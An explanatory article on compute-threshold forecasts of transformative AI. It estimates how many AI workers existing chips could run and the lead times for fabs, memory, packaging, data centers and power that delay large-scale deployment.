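# Hardware buildout lags in compute-threshold forecasts of AI

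## Compute thresholds and what an arrival date leaves out

A compute-threshold forecast estimates the year in which AI could match human abilities. The forecaster guesses how many calculations it would take to train such a system, projects how many a leading developer will be able to pay for each year, and picks the first year in which the developer can pay for enough. That date is for a single system. To do a large part of the world's work with it, companies also need enough chips, data centers and electricity to run it many millions of times over, and those take years to build. This extra wait is the hardware buildout lag.

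### Compute as a total and as a rate

The basic unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication that a chip performs. Today's AI systems are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers (parameters, or weights), and training is the process that sets those numbers. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* describes it as a massive amount of trial and error, in which a speech-recognition model, say, takes in a recording, outputs a guess at the words and then gets the right answer, millions of times. The sum of all the operations in that process is the training compute. For OpenAI's GPT-4 it came to about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by the figure in Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*

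Running a trained model takes additional compute. This runtime compute (also called inference compute) is a rate, the number of FLOP per second the model uses while it runs. Training compute is a total number of FLOP, so it relates to runtime compute roughly as distance relates to speed.

The compute stock, meaning all the AI hardware installed at a given time, is also measured as a rate, and multiplying it by running time gives a training total. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, considers a case in which the United States spends $244 billion a year for three years on chips as good as Nvidia's H100. That annual spending is the same share of the economy that NASA received at the peak of the Apollo program. At about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar, a 100-day training run on that hardware would total around 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, thousands of times the compute used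 to train GPT-4.

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a FLOP accomplishes more with this year's methods than with those of five years ago. Software efficiency measures this gain relative to a base year. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. If methods have become three times as efficient since the base year, 10²⁵ physical FLOP count as 3 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP. The threshold in a threshold forecast is an amount of effective training compute, which lets the forecaster set it once and count later changes in hardware and software as changes in supply.

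### The biological anchors report

The best-known forecast of this type is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft that Ajeya Cotra wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It aims to estimate the year in which one AI project might be able to get enough compute to train a "transformative model". TAI stands for transformative AI, and a transformative model is a single model that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies of it were run.

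Nobody knew how much compute such a model would need, so she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. That question has several reasonable answers, which she called anchors. For the ones she trusted most, the neural network anchors, the formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

Here F is the runtime compute of the model per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra's central estimate was 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴, and K·P^α is the number of training examples that a network of that size requires, with α around 0.8. H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. H was her biggest source of uncertainty,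 and she thought anything from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible. Because H multiplies all the other terms, a million-fold uncertainty in H makes the threshold uncertain by the same factor.

The table lists her six anchors and the weight she put on each. The medians come from Epoch AI's visual summary of the report.

| Anchor | What sets the training compute | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
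|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | The formula, H from 1 to 10³ seconds | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-scale runtime, as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | The formula, H from 10³ to 10⁶ seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The formula, H from 10⁶ to 10⁹ seconds | 10³⁷ | 15% |
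| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She gave the last 10% to the possibility that none of these would be enough. She also cut off the bottom of the distribution. AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft, took 10²³ FLOP to train. She reasoned that if that much compute could produce a transformative model, some company would already have trained one, or at least models with massive economic impact.

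Cotra combined this distribution of requirements with three trends. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit. The price of compute would halve about every two and a half years and level off after a million-fold improvement. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025 until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest country. The probability that someone could train the model by a given year is the share of the distribution that lies below the amount of compute affordable that year. Epoch AI reports that this probability reaches 10% in 2031, 50% in 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

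### What happened to the dates

Few people in the field would now defend the 2050 forecast, mainly because one of its growth rates was wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, draws on a report card by John Crox that compares the forecast's inputs with later data. Cotra's assumptions implied that the effective compute of the largest training runs would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical compute alone grew at that 3.6-fold rate, and algorithms contributed another factor of 3.0 a year, where she had allowed about 1.3.

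Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mostly from one study, which tracked the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. That amount fell 44-fold in seven years, or by half every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy one. Cotra had written that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

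Rough arithmetic shows how much the growth rate matters. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the median of the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴, some 300 billion times more. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close that gap in about 21 years, around 2041, while 10.7-fold growth would close it in 11, around 2031. Cotra's median was later than 2041 partly because her trends flatten out and partly because some of her anchors require more compute. When Crox put the newer growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the report, which adds AI's contribution to AI research, the forecast date was 2030.

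By 2022, Cotra had also moved her median to 2040. In 2026 she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in Planned Obsolescence, that her software-engineering forecasts from January 14 of that year already felt "much too conservative".

Forecasters still use this method, though its first dates no longer stand. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that regularly updates its timelines, also sets a required amount of effective compute, but derives it from METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, based on how long a human expert would take. Its milestone is an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is more concrete than a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and forecasters can check task lengths against new models every few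 months. However, the milestone still describes only what one system can do.

### One system, many copies

In Cotra's definition, a transformative model has its impact through "running many copies", but her date marks when somebody can afford to train the first.

Every running copy of a trained model needs hardware. This is easy to overlook because the model is a file of weights, which costs almost nothing to copy, and new copies, unlike new human workers, need no training. But to produce each word or decision, a chip has to run a calculation through the weights, and by Cotra's central estimate this takes 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for every copy that works at human speed. Running one copy faster doesn't reduce the computation needed per word. In an example that Epoch AI takes from Cotra's report, a model that uses a thousand times as many FLOP per second as the brain, and reads a thousand times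 as fast, uses the same number of FLOP per word as a person. Doing twice the work therefore takes twice the hardware, unless the software improves.

The arrival date is when a system that meets the threshold first exists. (Cotra's date is strictly a little earlier, since a developer can afford a training run before finishing one.) The substitution date is when AI does some stated large amount of the work that humans do now. The deployment gap is the time between the two dates. A substitution date needs a fixed list of work to count against, because the work people do changes over time. As Cotra points out, technology has already automated most of the labor that people did in 1500, which was mostly farming, and most people still have jobs. The natural unit for counting is the AI worker, the amount of running AI that does the work of one full-time human.

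Two forecasts can agree on the date of arrival and differ widely on the date of substitution. Suppose both put arrival at the start of 2032, when a 100-day training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP meets the threshold. That run uses about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP per second, which is all the world's AI hardware in the first forecast and 1% of it in the second. If each running copy uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and counts as one AI worker, and all the hardware switches to running copies once training ends, the first forecast starts with 1.4 million AI workers and the second with 140 million. If substitution means a billion AI workers, the hardware stock doubles every year and software does not improve, the second forecast reaches substitution before the end of 2034 and the first not until the middle of 2041. The numbers are invented, apart from the 10¹⁶ and the size of the run. A copy that works through the night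 would also do more hours than one person, which would bring both dates forward by the same amount.

A serious reply is that the hardware for a very large training run is itself enormous. Cotra and Piper estimate in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a lab able to replace its human employees with AI could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold, which would give a lab of a thousand people the equivalent of 100 million. A workforce of that size may make the buildout lag nearly irrelevant to how soon AI research speeds up. Replacing most of the work in an economy with billions of workers would take more hardware, and there the lag can still run to years.

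### From capability to impact

Capability, meaning that AI could do a task, is different from impact, meaning that AI does it. In 2020, Cotra sketched how one might automate customer service calls by fine-tuning a language model on transcripts, having it propose replies in real time, and letting a human step in when necessary. One good test can show whether a model handles a call well, but whether AI answers most of the world's calls depends on how many are in progress at the busiest hour, because each one uses part of a chip's capacity.

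AI capabilities can arrive without large economic effects for reasons unrelated to chips. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* looks at GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from a wide range of occupations. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. Epoch AI attributes this to the benchmark, which doesn't capture everything a job involves, so some of the apparent gap between capability and impact comes from overestimating capability. Slow adoption may also contribute. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs, and offers 10 years as a naive guess for AI. AI might also help organize its own adoption, which PCs couldn't do. Neither the 20-year nor the 10-year figure separates hardware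 delays from other causes.

To get from an arrival date to a substitution date, a modeler therefore needs several estimates that a threshold forecast can omit. These include the compute needed to run one AI worker at arrival, the size of the compute stock at that time, and how much of it the owners will spare from training the next model. The modeler also needs the rate at which the stock can grow, which depends on money and on how long factories, data centers and power plants take to build, and the rate at which software reduces the compute needed to run each AI worker. Another step is to define how much human work counts as large-scale substitution and estimate how much of that work is physical and so also requires robots. Adoption takes time too, but a modeler shouldn't simply add its delay to the hardware delay, because firms can reorganize while the hardware and infrastructure are being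 built. If reorganizing takes ten years and building takes five, the deployment gap is closer to ten years than to fifteen.

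## How many AI workers the existing chips can run at the threshold

When a training run ends, the chips that did it are free to run the finished model. That gives a simple way to estimate how many AI workers there could be on the arrival date. Call the training compute F (in FLOP), the length of the run T (in seconds) and the runtime compute of one AI worker r (in FLOP per second). To finish on time, the training cluster, meaning the linked chips that carry out the run, has to perform F/T FLOP per second. Each worker needs r of that, so

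starting workforce = F / (T × r)

If the threshold is 10²⁸ FLOP and the training run lasts 10⁷ seconds (about 116 days), the cluster performs 10²¹ FLOP per second. It can run one million AI workers if each needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a common estimate of what a human brain does, or 100,000 if each needs the 10¹⁶ that Cotra preferred.

A higher threshold delays arrival but makes the starting workforce larger, because the developer needs a bigger cluster to reach it. A longer training run makes the workforce smaller. If the developer spreads the same 10²⁸ FLOP over a full year, a cluster about a third the size is enough, and it can run only about a third as many workers.

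F divided by r is how long one AI worker could run on the compute used to train it. In the example this is 10¹³ seconds, or about 317,000 years. Most disagreements about the size of the starting workforce are disagreements about this ratio.

### Thinking longer instead of training more

The formula treats r as fixed, but developers can choose to spend more on it. A model often gives better answers if it runs for longer, because it can reason through more steps or try many solutions and keep the best one. A chess program does the same when it searches more moves before playing. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation built by Epoch AI, has an equation for how far this can go:

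equivalent training run = C × ι^(1/m)

C is the size of the largest training run so far, ι (iota) is how many times more runtime compute the model uses than its minimum, and m is the slope of the tradeoff between training and runtime compute. If m is 2 and ι is 100, a model trained on 10³⁰ FLOP can do tasks that would otherwise take a run of 10³¹. Epoch AI cites a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson for a slope between 1 and 2, and uses 2 as its default. Most single techniques can shift one or two orders of magnitude of compute between training and runtime. *GATE* caps ι at 10⁵ by default, and the developer has to train a larger model for tasks beyond that limit.

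The price of the extra thinking shows up in the number of workers. Epoch AI calculates "digital workers" separately for each task, by dividing the runtime compute assigned to task i by the runtime compute that one worker needs for it. That need is

R_i = (F_i / C)^m × 10^(γ₀ + γ₁·i)

F_i is the size of training run at which task i needs the least compute to run, and the first factor never falls below 1. If F_i is 10²⁸ FLOP, the developer has trained on 10²⁷ and the slope is 2, each worker needs 100 times as much compute, so r rises from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The cluster is also ten times smaller, so the formula gives 1,000 workers instead of a million. In general, making the run k times smaller divides the workforce by k^(m+1), so even a slope of 1 would cut it 100-fold here.

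Extra thinking could bring the arrival date forward by almost two years, which is how long it takes to reach a tenfold larger training run at the recent 3.6-fold annual growth in physical training compute. During those two years, AI could do the work, but there would be very little AI available to do it. Part of this shortage would go away without any special building effort, because each increase in the size of training runs also reduces the compute needed to run existing tasks.

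The second factor in the equation is the minimum compute needed to run an AI worker, which depends on how hard the task is. The index i goes from 0 for the easiest task to 1 for the hardest. By default, the easiest takes 10¹⁵ FLOP a year, based on early programs that read printed characters. The hardest takes 10²⁴ FLOP a year, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which Epoch AI got by starting from the brain and adding one to two orders of magnitude because brains are efficient. Epoch AI put the compute available for running AI at the start of 2025 at 10²⁸ FLOP a year. That is enough for 10,000 workers on the hardest tasks, or about 300 million on a task halfway along the scale.

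### What the formula leaves out

Some of the formula's omissions lead it to underestimate the workforce. It counts only the training cluster, though other chips can run the model too. It also ignores working hours, and a copy that never stops works as many hours as 4.2 people on a 40-hour week. Finally, it leaves out speed, though copies can work faster than people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, projects that a leading developer will run about a million copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its compute. Those copies would do the work of at least 50 million people.

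Chips serve models most efficiently when they handle many requests together, but this slows down each request. A company that wants very fast AI workers therefore gets less total work from the same hardware. That may still be worth it for research, where people are waiting for results.

The formula also assumes that chips are as productive at running a model as at training it, though they are usually less productive at running it. Meta reported reaching about 40% of peak speed when it trained Llama 3.1 405B. For running models, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, assume 5% to 30%. With those figures, the million workers in the example fall to between 125,000 and 750,000.

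A forecast that counts only FLOP will tend to overstate how many AI agents a cluster can run, partly because it leaves out the time chips spend waiting for data from memory. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), a chip has to read the model's weights and a record of everything the model has processed so far. When that record is long, the chip spends much of its time waiting. Agents build up long records because they work through many steps by themselves.

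The owner may also want the chips for something else. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects to the common picture in which a company trains an AI researcher on a large cluster and then runs millions of copies on that cluster. If the copies fill it, the company has nowhere to train the next model. The magazine guesses, very roughly, that 60% of a lab's compute would serve customers, 30% would train the next model and 10% would go to experiments. AI researchers would have to compete for compute with the experiments they are meant to run, and would be worth running only if their ideas were better than those of the human staff. This objection is strongest for research. A company that sells AI labor to other firms earns money from every chip it moves from training to running the model, so it has a reason to slow down training.

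### The chips installed now

Epoch AI measures the compute stock in H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100 (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some were still waiting for installation. 16 million were running if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, or 12 million if they take six. The stock had roughly tripled during the year, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026.

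The labs that would train a threshold model had less than half of this. The table gives the December 2025 medians and 90% ranges from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
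| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The other half runs open-weight models, recommender systems, image and video generators, scientific models and so on. It could also run AI workers if the workers' owners outbid the current users.

An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% of peak, the example run of 10²⁸ FLOP would need 2.5 million H100s for 116 days. That is more than any of these labs had, and between a sixth and a fifth of all the chips then operating. Running the new model on all the world's chips would raise the number of workers from one million to five or six million.

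Public evidence on how labs divide their compute comes mainly from OpenAI. In 2025 it split its compute about evenly between running models for users and R&D, which covers training and experiments. In 2024 the R&D share was higher, and Epoch AI estimates that most of it went to experiments and other research, not to final training runs. That estimate conflicts with Inference Magazine's guess that experiments take only 10%. It also means that the cluster for a final run can be a small part of a lab's hardware, so the lab could start with more AI workers than that cluster alone could run.

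Research is getting harder to separate from running models, because part of the research budget already pays for AI workers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month.

### A present-day estimate

Converting chips into workers requires knowing how much compute a current AI uses to do an hour of human work. The most careful public attempt is by Denain and colleagues, who looked at OpenAI and GPT-5 in autumn 2025. They estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models and that GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Combining these figures with data on ChatGPT usage, they got a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

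They then estimated the number of tokens in a day's work in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or around 240,000 tokens in eight hours. If GPT-5's tokens were as useful as a person's, OpenAI could run 80 million workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a human an hour. That is 800,000 to 8 million tokens per working day, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Their combined median was 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million.

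The same figures give a range for r for current agents. At 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour of human work, GPT-5 needs between 3 × 10¹² and 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, well below the 10¹⁵ usually assumed for the brain. This range applies only to software tasks that the model can already do, and r is undefined for tasks it can't do.

Dividing the same hardware by the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second gives only about 100,000 workers. Denain and colleagues call this 500 times smaller than their own estimate, but the ratio of 7 million to 100,000 is 70. Part of the gap arises because the brain calculation has each worker running 24 hours a day, while the token calculation uses an eight-hour day. With eight-hour days, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, 20 times smaller than 7 million.

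A third conversion uses prices. In *Compute as People*, a personal newsletter, Casey Milkweed combined API prices with the cost of running an H100 and found that an H100 does about an hour of expert work in half an hour, again on tasks that models can already do. One H100 running day and night would then do the work of about six people on eight-hour days.

The table applies these conversions to the world stock of chips. It assumes that half of the H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025, or 6 to 8 million, run AI workers for eight-hour days. The one-half share comes from OpenAI's split. All the totals are estimates made by multiplying published figures.

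| How much compute one worker needs | Workers per H100-equivalent | Estimated workers worldwide, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| As much as a brain, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 0.7 | 4–6 million |
| Milkweed's price comparison | 6 | 36–48 million |
| Denain and colleagues' combined median | 15 | 90–120 million |
| One GPT-5 token equals one token of human thought | 170 | 1.0–1.3 billion |

The last row is hard to believe because GPT-5 needed 3 to 33 times more tokens in METR's measurements than a person's thinking speed would suggest. Without that row, the range is about 4 to 120 million AI workers. The stock of chips has probably a little more than doubled since the date of those figures, so a reasonable estimate for autumn 2026 is 10 to 250 million AI workers, on tasks AI can already do. Even the top of that range is about 7% of the 3.6 billion human workers in *GATE*.

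01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives an outside estimate of 6.8 million AI workers for early 2026, near the bottom of the range. It gets this figure partly by dividing AI providers' annual revenue of roughly $90 billion by what an AI worker would cost. It assumes that each worker generates 57.6 million output tokens a month, or 100 a second for 160 hours, and that providers use half of their capacity. Revenue reflects what customers buy now, so an estimate based on it should be lower than one based on what the chips could do.

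The range may also change for reasons unrelated to the number of chips. By Epoch AI's measure, capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. But the chips are already in use, so new AI workers mostly have to displace other uses or wait for more chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, from May 2026, argues that a shortage is near if current trends continue, especially for agents that have to read long records, though it calls its estimates highly uncertain. The hourly price of these chips had risen by about 30% that year.

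### Why the ratio decides whether there is a gap

Whether the first system to reach the threshold can quickly do a large share of human work depends mostly on F/r. The table applies the starting formula to several published thresholds, assuming a run of 10⁷ seconds. For Cotra's anchors, it uses her runtime of 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

| Threshold | F (FLOP) | r (FLOP per second) | Workers on the training cluster |
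|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, lifetime anchor | 10²⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 100,000 |
| The example above | 10²⁸ | 10¹⁵ | 1 million |
| Cotra, short-horizon network | 10³² | 10¹⁶ | 1 billion |
| Cotra, medium-horizon network | 3 × 10³⁴ | 10¹⁶ | 300 billion |
| *GATE*, all tasks, default values | 3 × 10³⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 10 trillion |

In the first two rows the deployment gap could be long, since the world would need hundreds or thousands of times more computing capacity before AI workers numbered in the billions. In the last two rows there is no hardware gap, because anyone able to train such a system would already own more than enough chips to replace every human worker. Davidson's 2023 model, with a median threshold of 10³⁶ FLOP, also falls at this end of the range.

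Hardware limits therefore matter most for forecasts of early arrival. If AI that can do most jobs arrives within a few years, the threshold must be low enough for a developer to reach by then, so the cluster that reaches it will be relatively small. An Apollo-sized program that used 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days would have a cluster able to run 14 million AI workers at the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each. At 5 × 10¹³, a mid-range value for GPT-5, it could run about 280 million. That many workers would transform some industries but could not do most of the world's work.

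The table's thresholds are in effective FLOP, and its workforce figures assume that better software reduces runtime compute by the same factor as training compute. That assumption could easily be wrong. Suppose software efficiency in training has improved 1,000-fold by the time a developer reaches the short-horizon threshold. The physical training run is then 10²⁹ FLOP, and if running the model still takes as much compute as before, the cluster supports a million workers instead of a billion. If software instead reduces runtime compute by a larger factor than training compute, the workforce will be larger than the table shows. *GATE* doesn't help here because it uses a single measure of software efficiency for both.

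Extra thinking at runtime changes the number of workers just as much. With the default values in *GATE*, an AI model trained with about 1/300 of the full training requirement can do every task if it uses 10⁵ times the runtime compute on the hardest ones. At that point the cluster can run about 300,000 workers on those tasks, rather than 10 trillion. *GATE* therefore has a very large hardware gap if arrival means the first system that can do every task, but no gap if it means the first system that can do so without the extra runtime compute.

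## Lead times for fabs, accelerators, data centers and power

If AI that can do most jobs arrives early, the number of AI workers in the following years depends on how fast companies can add hardware. Making and installing AI chips, or accelerators, involves many suppliers. Toolmakers build the machines that print circuits. A chipmaker installs those machines in a factory, called a fab, to turn silicon wafers into processors. Memory makers supply the fast memory that sits beside each processor, a packaging plant joins the two into one unit, and a cloud company installs the finished units in a data center with enough electricity to run them. Each step has its own lead time, and most of these lead times are now years long.

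### Lithography machines and fabs

Lithography machines print circuits by projecting patterns of light onto a wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed for the most advanced chips. It sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that advanced fab equipment arrives 12 to 18 months after it is ordered.

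That estimate now applies only to buyers who have already ordered. In July 2026 ASML planned to expand EUV production by nearly a third a year, but Euronext reported that customers had booked almost all of the output through 2027. In October ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand. According to dpa-AFX's *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026), ASML is looking for ways to exceed the 30% increase announced for 2028. Some customers are asking about orders for 2030. A chipmaker that orders today will probably get its first machine in 2028 or later. ASML also sells upgrades that let installed machines process more wafers, which adds some capacity without a new building.

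Most of the advanced machines for processors go to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies, such as Nvidia, design. TSMC did about 90% of the world's advanced chip manufacturing in 2024, according to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), so its building times are close to the industry's. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. During the ramp, engineers tune the process and raise the yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. A new fab therefore reaches full output three to five years after construction starts.

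TSMC expects its second Arizona fab to start volume production more than a year after the building was finished. Construction was complete by April 2026. In October the company was still installing machines and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to the Chinese transcript of that month's call in 张's *台积电法说会* (2026).

Wei said in October that TSMC had nearly 20 plants under construction, more than ever before. Other fabs for its 3-nanometer chips should start volume production in Tainan in the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028, and in Japan in 2028. (Names like "3-nanometer" refer to a generation of manufacturing technology and no longer match any measurement on the chip.) TSMC also expects its capacity for 2-nanometer chips, the newest generation in production, to more than double in 2027. It used to stop adding capacity to a generation once it had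 reached its target, but it has dropped that rule for 3-nanometer chips because of demand from AI.

Existing fabs can supply some extra chips sooner. TSMC is converting 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer chips, and Epoch AI put the lead time for a major fab upgrade at about two years, including the wait for machines. TSMC could also shift capacity from other products, but high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, already made up 68% of its revenue in the third quarter. If the category's share of wafers is similar, giving it all of TSMC's capacity would increase its supply by less than half.

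Once a fab is running, a reasonable guess is that it takes about three months to turn a blank wafer into a shipped chip, based on TSMC's 82 days of inventory in the third quarter, which includes unfinished wafers.

### Memory and packaging

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips connected by vertical wires, and it can send data to a processor much faster than ordinary memory. By May 2026 the three big producers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, had sold most of their supply for the year, according to the Economist article *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* (2026). The article also reported that demand would probably exceed supply for at least three more years.

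Memory makers also need clean rooms and lithography machines, so a new memory fab probably takes about as long as a processor fab. They have started to expand, accounting for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter, and Tom's Hardware reported that ASML expects memory-related sales to rise by about 75% in 2026. Most of those machines won't add much supply until 2027 or 2028, because their owners must first install them and ramp up production. Better software could bring some relief earlier. In March Google presented TurboQuant, an algorithm that reduces the memory AI needs, and memory makers' share prices briefly fell.

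Processors and memory need different manufacturing processes, so they are made as separate chips. A packaging plant mounts them side by side on an interposer, a base layer whose wiring carries data between them faster and with less energy than a circuit board would. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. On TSMC's July earnings call (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), Wei said that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. When an analyst asked about EMIB, a competing method from Intel, he said he welcomed it because customers who could get chips packaged elsewhere would buy more wafers from TSMC.

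TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, still described CoWoS demand as strong in October and promised enough capacity to meet it, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The best clue to the lead time is CoPoS, a newer method TSMC is developing for very large packages. In April TSMC was building a pilot line for it and expected production a couple of years later. A plant that uses an established method should take less time.

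### Data centers and power

An AI data center is mostly a system for delivering electricity and removing heat. One rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs (the type of chip that does most AI computation) gives off 120 kilowatts of heat, about the average electricity consumption of 120 American homes. Air cooling can't remove that much heat, so the rack needs liquid cooling, which many older buildings lack.

Epoch AI estimated a typical lead time of one to two years for a data center with hundreds of thousands of GPUs, though xAI built its Colossus cluster in 122 days. For sites that draw more than a gigawatt, it estimated one to three years, but individual cases vary widely. The developer Crusoe aimed to bring its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts two years after starting construction, while Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. Epoch AI chose the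 low end because developers build these sites in phases, so the first buildings can open while work continues on the rest.

Local opposition can lengthen these lead times. According to a count cited by The Economist, opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion worth of American data-center projects in 2025. In April 2026 Maine's legislature voted to ban construction of data centers above 20 megawatts until November 2027. The governor vetoed the bill, but lawmakers in more than ten other states are considering similar ones.

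Power equipment can take longer to arrive than the building takes to construct. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* reports that some transformers, switchgear (the equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits) and gas turbines take two to five years to arrive. Epoch AI estimated that a large power plant would take two to three years. The largest American plants have historically taken two to six, but Epoch AI assumed that demand from AI would remove some of the old delays. That assumption looks optimistic for developers who have not yet ordered turbines, because the equipment alone can take two to five years.

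### Where the clock starts and stops

Epoch AI's 2025 table links these lead times to how much a single lab invests in compute, on the idea that each jump in scale is limited by a slower supplier.

| Main constraint | Lab's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
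| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a fab significantly | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI estimated that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute, and used that estimate to delay its forecast of compute spending. It expected new fabs to become necessary when demand reached tens or hundreds of millions of GPUs. The industry as a whole is already at about that scale. If the compute stock triples in 2026, as it did in 2025, manufacturers will sell about 40 million H100-equivalents that year.

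Other sources give figures for a new fab that range from under two years to seven, mostly because they count different things. TSMC's five to seven years covers developing a new generation of technology, building the capacity and ramping it up. Wei's two to three years covers only the fab. The 1.6 to 2.2 years cited in *GATE* probably covers only construction. Epoch AI counted from when investors credibly signal that they will fund the fab to somewhere between the first chips and full capacity, an endpoint it called ambiguous. Its estimate also includes permits. American fabs took around 2.5 years on average to build between 2010 and 2020, but federal environmental reviews averaged about 4.5 years over much of the same period. Epoch AI expected reviews to be less of an obstacle now.

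A fab's lead time depends on which stages are counted. Suppose a company commits money to a fab in January 2027, spends a year on permits, builds for two years, starts selling chips six months after that and reaches full output at the end of 2031. Its lead time could be given as two years for construction, three and a half years from commitment to first sales, or five years from commitment to full output.

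Lead times counted from a fab's announcement can understate how long it takes to build. TSMC announced its additional Tainan fab in October 2026 and plans to start volume production there in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. Fabs take two to three years to build, so this schedule seems too short unless TSMC had already prepared the site or begun construction. Output will still need to ramp up after volume production starts.

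The useful measure of lead time for the deployment gap is the time from the spending decision to full output. But a fab sells chips throughout its ramp, so some of the hardware arrives a year or two before full output.

### Stages that overlap and stages that wait

Most of the work can overlap, so the total lead time is far shorter than the 11 years given by adding up the midpoints of Epoch AI's table. A chipmaker can order machines while it builds the fab, memory makers can expand during the same years, and a cloud company can build a data center and apply for power before anyone has made the chips. Developers can sometimes apply for permits before they have funding.

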